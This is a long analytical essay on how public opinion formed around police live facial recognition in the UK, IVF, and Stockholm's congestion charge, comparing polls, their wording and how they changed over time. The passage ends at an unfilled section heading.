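Exposure to a robotaxi usually means getting a ride, but people scanned by a live facial recognition camera seldom see any benefit. If the system finds no match, it deletes their image. If officers make an arrest nearby, passers-by may be a little safer but will probably never hear about it. SWLondoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, about three for every 10,000 scans.

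### Two polls from 2019

The Met first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and began using it routinely in 2020. In July 2019, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed 4,109 British adults with the pollster YouGov. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that 55% wanted the government to restrict police use, and 29% were uncomfortable with the police using it in any circumstances. Even so, about 70% supported its use in criminal investigations.

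In a poll for the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) three months later, almost two in three Britons disagreed with the police using artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition, to identify suspects (The Star, *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech*, 2019).

Opinion is unlikely to have reversed between July and October. The difference probably came from the wording, since the RSA's question put AI first and the Ada Lovelace Institute's put the crime first. The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) shows the same effect within a single survey of over a thousand Londoners. Asked about police use of AI in general, 40% were opposed and 33% in favour, but at least 60% supported almost every specific use described to them, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders. A forecaster in 2019 could have predicted either broad acceptance or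 a backlash, depending on whether they relied on the RSA's poll or the Ada Lovelace Institute's.

### How use grew

Biometric Update's *Facial recognition still far from a black and white issue in UK* cites a count of 247,000 faces scanned in London during part of 2023, with a dozen arrests. The 2025 total was about fourteen times as high. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had live systems, and all 43 could search images retrospectively. The government had announced 40 more camera vans that January, and the Met had been testing fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, since October 2025.

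People rarely noticed any of this. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, surveyed 3,920 people in January 2025 for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Only 422 had seen or heard of the police using it in their own area. Nearly half of them had found out through social media, while 29%, or about 3% of the whole sample, mentioned police vans as a source.

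### What the polls of 2025 and 2026 asked

The Home Office drew its sample at random from a panel representing people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. It asked how far they supported or opposed "the use of facial recognition technology in policing", which covers all three kinds, and 64% supported it while 11% opposed it. The questionnaire, *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, puts this question straight after a list of possible concerns, so respondents had just read some objections.

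They were more cautious about particular uses. The 88% who accept live scanning for suspects include 29% who accept it only "sometimes". Only 36% thought live scanning always or usually acceptable in areas with little crime, compared with 79% in areas with a lot of crime. About 61% accepted it on high streets and 37% on residential streets. From a list of benefits, 75% chose catching criminals and only 23% chose feeling safer themselves, which fits the idea that individuals gain little from scanning.

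The survey also gives a rough measure of moral opposition. About 8% of respondents said that live scanning for suspects is never acceptable. When the researchers showed this group a list of crimes, 54% accepted it for murder, and only 30% still refused it for every crime, which is between 2% and 3% of the whole sample. As with genetically modified food, most people who said "never" made exceptions when asked a more specific question. However, the list may understate moral opposition, because someone who objects to scanning thousands of innocent people might still tick "murder" when asked about offences.

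In February 2026 the polling company Ipsos, working with the *Daily Mail*, surveyed 970 adults aged 18 to 75 online. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* leads with the finding that 64% supported the government's plan for 40 new vans and 17% opposed it. In the question, Ipsos told respondents that the vans would scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas "to identify wanted criminals", but did not mention errors or what happens to the images.

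This 64% does not confirm the Home Office's 64%, because the two questions were about different things. Ipsos also asked the Home Office's general question almost word for word, and 57% were in favour and 19% against (Ipsos 2026, full tables).

Face Int, a company that sells biometric security, paid the pollster Opinium to survey 2,000 British adults. McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, reports that 61% feared an error could wrongly implicate them in an incident, and 69% thought the public should have a say in how the police introduce the technology. Face Int published more results in June, apparently from the same survey. Tarre (2026), in *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition*, reports that 73% supported its use by the police and security forces, so people evidently can fear an error and still support the technology.

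| Sponsor and date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July 2019 | Police use in criminal investigations | About 70% in favour |
| RSA, October 2019 | Police using AI, such as facial recognition, to identify suspects | Almost two-thirds against |
| Home Office, January 2025 | Use in policing generally | 64% in favour, 11% against |
| Ipsos with the *Daily Mail*, February 2026 | Use in policing generally | 57% in favour, 19% against |
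| Ipsos with the *Daily Mail*, February 2026 | 40 more vans to find wanted criminals | 64% in favour, 17% against |
| Face Int, published June 2026 | Use by police and security forces | 73% in favour |

No two rows make a proper trend, but the two general questions come closest. Answers to them suggest that support fell by seven points in a year. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but some or all of it could come from differences between the surveys. Ipsos left out people over 75, and older people are the most supportive. It also used a different kind of online sample.

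### London, where support fell

London has a better series of surveys, run by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the Met and interviews more than 19,000 Londoners a year in their homes. MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview* reports that 77% supported using live facial recognition to identify violent criminals in the year to June 2026, seven points lower than the year before. With samples this large, the fall is not sampling error.

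The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported "an 8% increase in scepticism" among Londoners in *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026). It did not name the survey, but it was probably this one, because support fell from 84% to 77%, a relative fall of about 8%. Scepticism need not have risen by the same amount, because some people who stopped supporting the technology may have become neutral instead of opposed.

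The wording favours support. According to the script in MOPAC's *Public Attitude Survey (PAS) Q4 2025-26*, interviewers first explain that the technology "helps to prevent and detect crime" and that the system immediately deletes the image of anyone who does not match. They do not mention false alerts. The survey therefore probably overstates Londoners' unprompted support. But the fall in support is harder to explain by wording, provided that interviewers read out the same text in both years.

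Distrust of the police may have caused part of it. Trust in the Met fell from 74% to 70% over the same period. In October 2025 the BBC broadcast an undercover investigation of officers at Charing Cross police station. Weekly trust had been between 70% and 75%, but after the broadcast it stayed around 65% for about three months (MOPAC, 2026).

A simple calculation suggests that this was not the main cause. In late 2022, MOPAC found that people who distrusted the Met were about 25 points less likely to support live facial recognition. If 4% of Londoners went from trusting the Met to distrusting it, and their support fell to match, overall support would fall by one point (4% of 25). In the Home Office survey, 81% of people who completely trusted the police supported facial recognition, compared with 30% of those with no trust in them. Even that 51-point gap would produce a fall of only about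 two points. The calculation would understate the effect if many Londoners still trusted the Met but less firmly than before.

Use also grew during those twelve months. According to *Facial Recognition*, a page by the civil liberties group Liberty, the Met doubled its weekly live deployments between July 2025 and July 2026. Support therefore fell as the cameras spread, whereas support for robotaxis in San Francisco rose as the cars spread. Perhaps the difference is that San Franciscans got a taxi service, while Londoners got more cameras. But many things happened in London that year, including a national consultation on the law, and a single drop in support can't show which of them caused it.

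### Scotland, before any live use

Scottish police use facial recognition to search images after the fact but not to scan crowds, so Scots are judging the live version before it is deployed. Police Scotland, the national force, held a year-long "national conversation" about it and then surveyed the public. Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland* reports that people were almost evenly split on its use in general. About 60% were comfortable with each of three scenarios the police described, but people who wrote comments tended to reject the technology.

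The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, an independent watchdog, found much more support. In 2025, 72% agreed that the police should use technology in public places to recognise faces and identify people who may be wanted. Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing* reports a rise of six points since 2021, with support increasing from 69% to 77% among women and from 61% to 67% among men. The question, as reported, mentions people who may be wanted but not everyone else the camera scans, which may explain why support was so much higher than in the Police Scotland survey.

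The Commissioner's two surveys are comparable, and they show opinion becoming more favourable without any live deployment. Support in London also rose at first, from 80% in late 2022 to 84% in the year to June 2025, though MOPAC was moving from telephone to home interviews at the start of that period. London's support fell only afterwards, and the Commissioner has not yet repeated the question. If Scottish support holds steady in the next survey, London's fall is more likely to be due to the cameras or the Met than to a change in the national mood. Scotland should remain a useful comparison for a while, because its government has said it will settle whether live use is lawful before allowing it (Computer Weekly, *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach*, 2026).

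### The United States

American polls are also hard to compare because the questions changed. In June 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans trusted police to use facial recognition responsibly and 59% thought it acceptable for police to use it to look for security threats in public places. In November 2021 Pew asked instead whether widespread police use would be good for society. About 46% called it a good idea, 27% called it a bad one, and 27% were unsure.

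The drop from 59% to 46% between the two Pew surveys cannot be put down to wrongful arrests, because approving "widespread use" goes further than approving its use to look for threats, and Pew offered an unsure answer. One wrongful arrest did become public between the surveys, in June 2020. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, that January for a theft he had not committed, after a false match. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a match, most of them Black.

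The racial gap in trust existed before the Williams case. In the 2019 survey, 61% of white adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 43% of Black adults.

San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the city's police from using facial recognition in May 2019, without a public vote. In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which loosened controls on police use of drones, cameras and other surveillance technology. Proposition E was not a vote on the facial recognition ban, so the result cannot show that voters had turned against it. At most, it suggests that a majority wanted the police to have more technology at a time when many were worried about crime.

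### Wrongful matches and trust in the police

Wrongful matches are rare in live use but more troubling in retrospective searches. POST reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and the Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. Retrospective searches use poorer images, and tests of a commonly used system in 2025 found more false matches for Black and Asian faces. In one test, at a particular setting, the false match rate for Black women was 9.9%. Liberty's journalists reported that police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in a town he had never visited after a retrospective search wrongly matched him. Essex Police paused their live cameras after a University of Cambridge study found racial bias.

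If errors drove opinion, the groups most exposed to them should be the most opposed. The table uses MOPAC's figures to show the gap, in percentage points, between each of four groups of Londoners and London as a whole.

| Londoners | Support for live use to identify serious criminals, late 2022 | Trust in the Met, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | +7 | +6 |
| Black | −5 | −8 |
| Mixed ethnicity | −8 | −14 |
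| LGBT+ | −22 | −14 |

Support follows trust fairly closely but fits the error rates less well. Asian Londoners were more supportive than average, and LGBT+ Londoners, who have no known higher risk of a false match, were the least supportive. The two columns are more than three years apart, so Londoners in 2022 could not have known about the 2025 tests. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since Asian respondents to the Home Office survey were among those more likely to say that live scanning for suspects is never acceptable.

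Some minority respondents seem to weigh privacy differently. In the Ipsos poll, 58% of white respondents and 57% of minority ethnic respondents supported facial recognition in policing. But when they had to choose, 56% of white respondents would give up some privacy in public to help the police catch more criminals, compared with 41% of minority respondents. The 41% figure comes from only 129 people, so it could be off by several points in either direction.

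These differences may also reflect who gets scanned. A London Assembly press release cites Big Brother Watch's finding that officers in South Wales were almost four times as likely to use the phone-based check on non-white people as on white people. Even if the check gives a correct match or no match, it is unpleasant for someone who thinks the officer picked them because of their race.

No pollster seems to have questioned the same people before and after a wrongful arrest became public, so any national effect is undocumented. Groups already differed in 2019, when 46% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents wanted a right to opt out of facial recognition, compared with 56% of those from minority ethnic groups. Incidents since then may have confirmed people's suspicions more often than they created them.

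The source of distrust can also change. The Police Foundation's survey found that 50% of white Londoners and 46% of ethnic minority Londoners trusted the Met. Among Labour voters, 62% trusted it, compared with 31% of Green voters. An early poll broken down only by ethnicity would have missed what is now the larger division.

### Does majority support amount to consent?

British police forces describe their work as "policing by consent", meaning that their authority depends on public approval. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, appealed to that approval in June 2026 when he announced fixed cameras for the West End. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, he cites support from around 80% of Londoners as clear evidence of public confidence. MOPAC's figure, which is close to his, came from a question about violent and other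 serious offenders that followed a description of the technology's benefits.

Local consultation can have the same weakness. Computer Weekly describes an email in which a Met officer asked for views on a planned operation in one area. The officer explained how the technology had helped find a man wanted for domestic violence, mentioned no drawbacks, and then asked whether it seemed a good idea.

People who consent to something should have a reasonable idea of what it is. In January 2025, 25% of respondents to the Home Office survey had heard a lot or a fair amount about facial recognition in policing, and 11% had never heard of it. About 34% had never heard of the phone-based kind. In the Ipsos poll a year later, 52% had heard a great deal or a fair amount, though its online sample may simply have been better informed.

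More knowledge doesn't necessarily mean less support. The Home Office found that Black respondents and people over 55 were both more likely than others to know about police use of facial recognition, but Black respondents were more likely to oppose it and people over 55 were more likely to support it.

Misunderstandings about the law do more damage to the claim of consent. Britain has no act of Parliament specifically about police facial recognition, so the police rely on common law, general legislation and their own policies. In 2023 the campaign group Privacy International found that 42% of people knew there was no specific law, a quarter thought there was one, and a third did not know. In a survey for the data protection regulator, the ICO, 48% thought the current regulation of police use was appropriate, and 38% were neutral. Some of that 48% presumably had in mind rules that do not exist.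 Only 42% thought all forces followed the same rules, although 91% thought they should.

Much of the public's support is also conditional. Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people in a July 2026 Deltapoll survey said the police should use facial recognition only once laws are in place. Liberty paid for that poll and campaigns for a halt. Face Int has the opposite interest, but it got a compatible result in the Opinium survey. EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that 70% of Londoners in that survey supported police use, while more than half wanted it only where there were clear public benefits and strong safeguards. People who support police use on the assumption that such safeguards exist have not agreed to it without them.

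There are reasonable replies to this. Hardly anyone could describe the rules on X-rays, yet we don't assume patients reject them. The High Court ruled in April 2026 that the Met's policy complies with human rights law, so the lack of a dedicated act does not mean a lack of safeguards. Citizens also normally give consent through elected bodies, which can examine details that a poll leaves out. The London Assembly did something like this in July 2026, when it backed lawful and transparent use and wanted every borough council to say whether it supported deployment (*Mayor should gauge London Boroughs' support for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

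Given these replies, live facial recognition may be legitimate, but the poll figures still don't prove that it is. Unlike a patient, who can refuse an X-ray, a pedestrian can avoid a scan only by covering up or taking another route. Of the Home Office's respondents, 21% said they would avoid a scanned area or consider doing so, and the majority's approval doesn't mean that those people consent.

The government now plans to introduce the missing law. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the Home Office promises specific police powers and an independent oversight body, citing its own 2025 survey as evidence. If Parliament passes such a law, pollsters could repeat the Deltapoll question to see whether people who wanted a law first now support police facial recognition. If most of them remain opposed, the missing law was probably not their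 real objection.

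## In vitro fertilisation: a moral objection that faded

Some critics rejected in vitro fertilisation (IVF) outright before it had produced a child. By contrast, hardly anyone in England and Wales would refuse live facial recognition for every crime, including murder. In IVF, doctors take eggs from a woman's ovary, fertilise them with sperm in a laboratory dish, and put one or more of the embryos into her womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe made it work in England, where Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born on 25 July 1978.

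### The arguments and the replies

The American theologian Paul Ramsey thought the United States should not allow IVF, "not now, not ever". In testimony to a federal ethics board, republished as *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), he argued that IVF would deepen the country's division over abortion, was an assault on marriage, and might produce a damaged human being.

Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature* reported in 1978 that, in Ramsey's view, the parents' right to have children could never justify imposing a risk of damage on the child. Animal experiments could not fully rule out that risk, so someone would have to be the first to impose it on a child who could not consent. On that reasoning, healthy babies would not answer the objection, because the attempt was wrong even if the baby turned out well.

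Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist, asked in the title of a 1971 article whether in vitro fertilisation experiments were "unethical experiments on the unborn". The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) reprinted the article for Congress. Kass was unsure of the moral status of an early embryo but thought it might deserve protection because it is alive and develops continuously into a fetus. He added that an embryo made in the laboratory, unlike one from an accidental pregnancy, is created on purpose, and its existence does not conflict with any woman's rights.

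The Catholic Church had opposed IVF since the 1950s. It already rejected contraception for separating sex from having children, and a spokesman for the Archdiocese of New York said the objection to IVF was the same argument in reverse, since IVF separates having children from sex. Catholics who believed that life begins at conception also objected that many embryos die in the process. Two Catholic ethicists, Andre Hellegers and Richard McCormick, estimated that Edwards and Steptoe had lost about 200 embryos before their first success. They thought that anything that might be a human life should get the benefit of the doubt.

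The replies appear in the ethicist LeRoy Walters's survey of the debate, in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Edwards pointed out that many people accepted the contraceptive coil, which almost certainly expels embryos from the womb. The theologian George Lobo noted that about half of all embryos die in the first two weeks of ordinary reproduction, and that an embryo can still split into twins then. The high natural death rate is a weak argument by itself, because natural deaths don't make killing permissible. Twinning is a better argument, since it is hard to see how an embryo that may become two people is already one person.

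Rabbi Seymour Siegel told *Time* that the Browns were trying to obey the commandment to have children, and that when nature prevented this, it was desirable to outwit nature.

### Before the first birth

It is hard to say how many ordinary people shared the critics' views before 1978. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1972 that the loudest criticism of genetic engineering, which it took to include IVF, came from scientists and ethicists, and that the public had not yet voiced concerted criticism. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that concern about IVF had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites until the news of Louise Brown.

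The American Experience documentary *Test Tube Babies* gives a different impression, that many Americans were horrified when Edwards and Steptoe's progress became known in 1969. Histories of IVF usually cite a Harris survey from that year in which a majority reportedly thought it was against God's will. If so, opinion moved from a majority against IVF to a clear majority in favour within nine years, and the first IVF baby was born only in the last few days of that period. But people can think IVF is against God's will and still not want to stop a childless couple from using it. The size of the change is unknown without a survey that used the same question in both years.

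The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday, Louise* argues that the public reacted to IVF in 1978 with fascination and approval. It objects to the usual story that the public was hostile at first and later accepted IVF, which people use to predict that the public will also get used to cloning and designer babies. Polls from August 1978 support its claim about the initial reaction.

### August 1978

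According to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, Gallup questioned 2,684 adults between 4 and 7 August, less than two weeks after the birth. About 93% had heard of the baby, and 42% of those could explain the procedure correctly. Interviewers then described it to everyone, adding that the baby was "born like other babies", and asked whether they opposed the operation because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let a husband and wife have a child they otherwise could not have. In response, 60% were in favour and 27% opposed, and 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they needed to.

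Gallup offered only one reason for opposing IVF, that it was unnatural, so people who worried about embryos or birth defects had to choose that answer or none. Harris telephoned 1,501 women over the same few days and found weaker support, with 52% approving, 24% disapproving and 24% unsure. Only 10% of the women Gallup questioned had no opinion, perhaps because Gallup's sympathetic description helped unsure people to decide.

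Harris also found that 85% thought the procedure should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children. So at least a third of women would have allowed IVF without approving of it. Only 5% thought it should never be available, while 63% wanted to hold it back until further tests showed its effect on birth defects.

Among the women who disapproved, 47% said IVF was unnatural and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. Some may have given both answers, so counting both as moral objections, between 11% and 18% of all women objected morally. Moral objection was already a minority view by the time pollsters measured it carefully.

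### The decades since

The table compares the 1978 surveys with Gallup's May 2024 poll of about 1,000 adults, reported in *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

| | August 1978 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of IVF (1978); morally acceptable (2024) | 60% | 82% |
| Opposed to IVF (1978); morally wrong (2024) | 27% | 10% |
| Doctors may discard spare embryos (1978, women only); destroying frozen embryos is acceptable (2024) | 45% | 49% |
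| Doctors may not discard them (1978, women only); destroying them is wrong (2024) | 40% | 43% |

Opposition to IVF seems to have fallen by 17 points, but the surveys asked different questions. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* describes a similar fall, from 28% opposed in 1978 to 12% who called IVF morally wrong in a 2013 Pew poll. Pew also let people answer that it was not a moral issue, and 46% did. The drop to 10% or 12% looks much smaller when compared with the 11% to 18% of women who gave moral reasons or called IVF unnatural in 1978. The moral objection probably did fade, but by less than the headline figures, and much of the early opposition may have come from people worried about safety.

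Australia has the best series of polls on IVF, because pollsters there asked the same question 14 times between 1981 and 2001. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports approval of IVF for helping married couples who couldn't have children. One of the researchers, Carl Wood, had worked on Australia's first IVF pregnancies. Approval was 77% in July 1981, when the country's first IVF babies were being born, and fell by about eight points the next year. Kovacs and colleagues suspect this was due to publicity about discarded embryos. Approval averaged 75% in the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997 and 86% in those of 2000 and 2001.

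Even after healthy children were born through IVF, approval of the procedure in Australia averaged no higher for about fifteen years than it had at the start.

### Possible reasons for the change

The most obvious explanation for the change is that the children were healthy. By 2003, according to Kiefer, more than a million people had been born through IVF. The women who told Harris in 1978 that they wanted more tests first would presumably have turned against IVF if many of these children had been ill. Good results may have been necessary for acceptance, but they don't explain why people would stop thinking IVF was unnatural.

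From the beginning, support for IVF depended heavily on sympathy for the people using it. In the Harris survey, 85% of the women wanted IVF to be available to infertile married couples, but only 22% wanted it available to single women who couldn't have children, 21% to unmarried couples and 11% to gay and lesbian people. In Australia, support for single women using donor sperm rose from 18% in 1993 to 38% in 2000, and for lesbian women from 7% to 31%. Attitudes to gay people and unmarried mothers were changing in those years anyway, so IVF may not have caused these increases.

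Knowing a family with an IVF child probably helped too, since nearly two in every hundred Australian births were from IVF by 2001. None of these surveys compares people who know such a family with people who don't. That comparison would be open to a selection effect, because parents are more likely to tell friends they expect to approve.

Average opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind, through generational replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. In Gallup's 1978 poll, 71% of people under 30 favoured IVF and 21% opposed it, compared with 47% and 36% of people aged 50 or over. Nearly all of the older group had died by 2024. If everyone alive in 2024 had held the views of the under-30s of 1978, support would have been 71%, which accounts for half of the actual rise from 60% to 82%. The rest must come from people who changed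 their minds, from later generations that were even more supportive, or from the change in the question.

The Australian figures allow a better estimate because the question stayed the same. If a fifth of the population was replaced between the earlier and later groups of surveys, and the newcomers were 24 points more favourable than the people who died (the gap between young and old Americans in 1978), approval would have risen by about five points. It rose by eleven, so some Australians probably changed their minds.

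Even this may overstate the effect of generational replacement. Young people in 1978 may have liked IVF because they were about to have children, in which case they could have lost interest as they aged. In the Harris survey, 66% of women who planned to have children approved, compared with 52% of all women. To separate the effects of age and generation, researchers would have to ask the same generation the same question at 25 and at 65, and no poll here does that.

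The description of the procedure changed as well. In 1978 pollsters asked about a "test tube baby" operation, and in 2024 about in-vitro fertilization, which sounds like routine medicine. The new wording may have made people more comfortable with IVF, but not every change in how it was presented did. *Magazine science*, a paper by historians at the University of Cambridge, compares a 1969 cover of *Life*, which showed a fetus in a dish beside a mother and baby, with *Time*'s 1978 cover, which had a test tube and no mother. The historians see a shift towards thinking of the embryo as a separate being that begins at fertilisation, which would make people more worried about embryos. A pollster could measure the effect of the poll wording by reading the 1978 description to half of a sample today and the modern one to the other half.

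### Embryos and churches

Opinion on discarding embryos has barely moved in 46 years. Walters had hoped that doctors would fertilise one egg at a time and freeze the remaining eggs, which would have removed much of the problem, but clinics commonly create more embryos than they use. Since 82% of Americans accept IVF and 43% think destroying frozen embryos is wrong, at least a quarter hold both views. Some of them may want clinics to donate every spare embryo, and others may not know that clinics destroy them.

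Many people have no firm opinion on destroying IVF embryos. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) gave respondents a middle option, and 40% neither favoured nor opposed a law against it. About a quarter favoured such a law and a third opposed it.

In Australia, approval of couples donating spare embryos to others rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993. Disapproval was 30% in both years, while the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, matching the rise in approval.

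The Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who found medical research using stem cells from human embryos morally acceptable rose from 52% in 2002 to 63% in 2025. Polls on embryo research are easy to cite selectively. Levin (2008), in *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates*, describes a Senate debate in which one senator cited 72% support for stem cell research, while another cited a large majority against human cloning.

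The churches that objected have mostly kept their position. The Catholic Church formally restated its rejection of IVF in 1987. In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, urged its members to use only fertility treatments that respect an embryo's right to life.

In 1978, 56% of American Catholics already favoured IVF, despite their church's teaching against it. Among all Americans, 51% of those who had been to church in the past week were in favour, compared with 65% of the rest. By 2024, 63% of weekly churchgoers found IVF morally acceptable, compared with 91% of people who seldom or never attended. The gap appears to have doubled, from 14 points to 28, although the two polls defined churchgoers differently.

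### The Alabama ruling and after

In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped offering IVF for fear of liability if embryos were destroyed, and resumed a few weeks later, after the state exempted them from prosecution. *Four in Five Americans Say IVF Should Be Legal* (Russell, 2024) found in February that two in three Americans disagreed with the court. *A new poll says 6 in 10 adults support IVF* (Flanders), an article on a website that opposes the procedure, reported that in July 62% of adults favoured protecting access to IVF.

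Gallup first asked that May whether IVF was morally acceptable, so the 82% who said it was cannot be compared with an earlier figure to see whether the ruling changed anyone's mind. In the same poll, 43% wanted the law to give embryos some rights and 51% did not. Such rights were favoured by 64% of Republicans and opposed by 73% of Democrats, though large majorities of both found IVF itself acceptable.

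Gallup has no newer figure for IVF, which is not among the 20 practices listed in its *Values and Beliefs* (2026). Acceptance of the closest practices on the list fell. Birth control, the only practice that ranked above IVF in 2024, went from 90% in 2025 to a record low of 83% in 2026, and embryonic stem cell research went from 63% to 59%, a change within the margin of error. Support for IVF may have slipped too, but these figures don't show whether it did.

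### Fading is not refutation

Opinion polls can measure whether a moral objection has faded, meaning that fewer people hold it, but not whether anyone has refuted it by showing that one of its premises is false or that its conclusion doesn't follow.

Ramsey's fear for the children was partly a factual claim, and the good health of millions of children born through IVF counts heavily against it. But he also claimed that it is wrong to take an unknown risk with a child's life in order to have that child. Louise Brown's good health doesn't settle this, just as getting home safely doesn't show that it was right to drive drunk. The Catholic argument depends even less on results, because it concerns how children should be conceived.

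Other critics expected people to get used to IVF and then accept something worse. The British MP Leo Abse feared in 1978 that parents would one day choose embryos by eye colour and probable IQ. Doctors can now test embryos for genetic conditions before implanting them, and an article in The Conversation raises the concern that the success of these techniques has made Americans complacent. One would expect objections to fade whether Abse was right or IVF was harmless all along, so the fading doesn't favour either view.

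Hellegers and McCormick wrote that the question of the embryo could not be "decreed out of existence by simply going ahead". Doctors went ahead with IVF, and 43% of Americans still think it is wrong to destroy the leftover embryos. IVF shows that a moral objection to a technology can lose much of its support within a lifetime. Showing that the objection was also mistaken would require answering Kass and Ramsey's arguments, not just citing polls.

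## Congestion charging: a trial followed by a vote

The wording of the American polls on IVF changed between 1978 and 2024, and no decision depended on the answers. Stockholm's congestion charge allows a better test. In 2006 the city charged drivers for seven months, switched the system off, and let residents vote on whether to bring it back. From 2004 to 2011, researchers asked people how they would vote.

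### How the trial came about

*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes a ring of 18 charging points on the main roads into the inner city. Cameras photograph each number plate and the car's owner gets a monthly bill. During the trial, most drivers carried an electronic tag and the cameras were a backup, but the cameras worked so well that officials later dropped the tags. Each crossing, in either direction, cost between €1 and €2 on weekdays from 6:30 to 18:30, up to €6 a day.

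Few people in Stockholm wanted a congestion charge. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised no road tolls during the next term. The Green Party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and the mayor's party gave way. Opponents, confident they would win, called for a referendum, and politicians agreed to hold one after the trial.

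The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006, the referendum followed in September, and the charge became permanent in August 2007. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012), traffic across the ring settled at about a fifth below its 2005 level during the trial, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. When the charge stopped, most of the traffic came back, though it stayed 5% to 10% below the old level. After the charge returned, traffic was 18% to 20% lower every year up to 2011, even though the number of jobs in the county grew by more than a tenth.

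### From a third to two-thirds

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compiles six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The table shows the share who would certainly or probably vote yes, excluding the undecided, along with the referendum result.

| Date | Who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Stockholm county | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | Stockholm county | 34% |
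| April 2006, during the trial | Stockholm county | 53% |
| September 2006, referendum | Voters in the city | 53% |
| December 2007 | City of Stockholm | 65% |
| 2010 | City of Stockholm | 67% |
| 2011 | Urban core of the county | 68% |

Published accounts give different starting points for this rise. Support in 2005 was 34% excluding undecided respondents and 30% including them. Börjesson and colleagues put it at 36%, probably because they were describing the city, where support was about three points higher than in the county. The sample also changed from the county to the city between 2006 and 2007, which may account for about three points of the rise between those years.

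The 53% referendum figure excludes blank ballots, which probably explains why Hårsman and Quigley's *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* gives 52%. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding votes, and including those produces a majority against the charge. But only municipalities with centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition to the charge held votes, so the combined count overstates opposition in the county.

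If Stockholm had voted at the end of 2005, the charge would have lost by about two to one. The April 2006 poll, taken after only four months of experience with the charge, predicted the result almost exactly.

### Why opinion turned

Support for the charge did not closely follow belief that it reduced congestion. Eliasson compared the two to test the usual explanation, that people doubted the charge would work and changed their minds when they saw the streets clear. He used surveys that had also asked what effect the charge would have, or had had, on congestion. Belief in its benefits rose only a little when the trial began, then stayed level for a year while support climbed another 12 points. By 2010 and 2011 that belief was back to roughly its 2004 level, but support had not dropped.

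Support also rose whether or not people thought the charge had benefits. It went from a low of 63% to 90% among those who saw large benefits, and from 35% to as much as 77% among those who saw some. It more than tripled among those who thought the charge did nothing.

The cost to drivers explains the change no better. At the low point, only 15% of drivers who expected to pay often supported the charge, compared with 53% of frequent payers in 2011. Support among people who would never pay also fell before the trial and recovered afterwards, and it fell further than in any other group.

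However, time and money did influence how strongly people supported the charge. Hårsman and Quigley compared the referendum results across small areas of the city and estimated that a 10% shorter commute raised the yes vote by about two points, while a 10% rise in the cost of commuting lowered it by about four. Areas that voted for the centre-right parties, which opposed the charge, were also more likely to vote no. These differences existed before and after the trial, but support rose across the whole city. An early poll would therefore have identified the likely opponents fairly well but greatly overestimated their number.

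Eliasson argues that people judged road pricing by their existing views on subjects such as taxes or the environment, which resembles the anchoring that researchers proposed for driverless cars. Before the trial, the debate was about a broken promise and, as some drivers heard it, about whether driving was immoral. Only 3% of newspaper articles on the charge were positive then, and 39% were negative. By the spring of 2006, 42% were positive. After the referendum the charge had a democratic mandate, and a centre-right government earmarked the revenue for a new bypass, which suggested to motorists that the policy was not meant to get rid of driving.

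This account fits the odd fact that people who paid nothing changed their attitudes as much as everyone else. Eliasson admits that the account is partly speculative, and other researchers give more weight to the status quo effect, the tendency to favour an arrangement because it is already in place.

### Did people know they had changed their minds?

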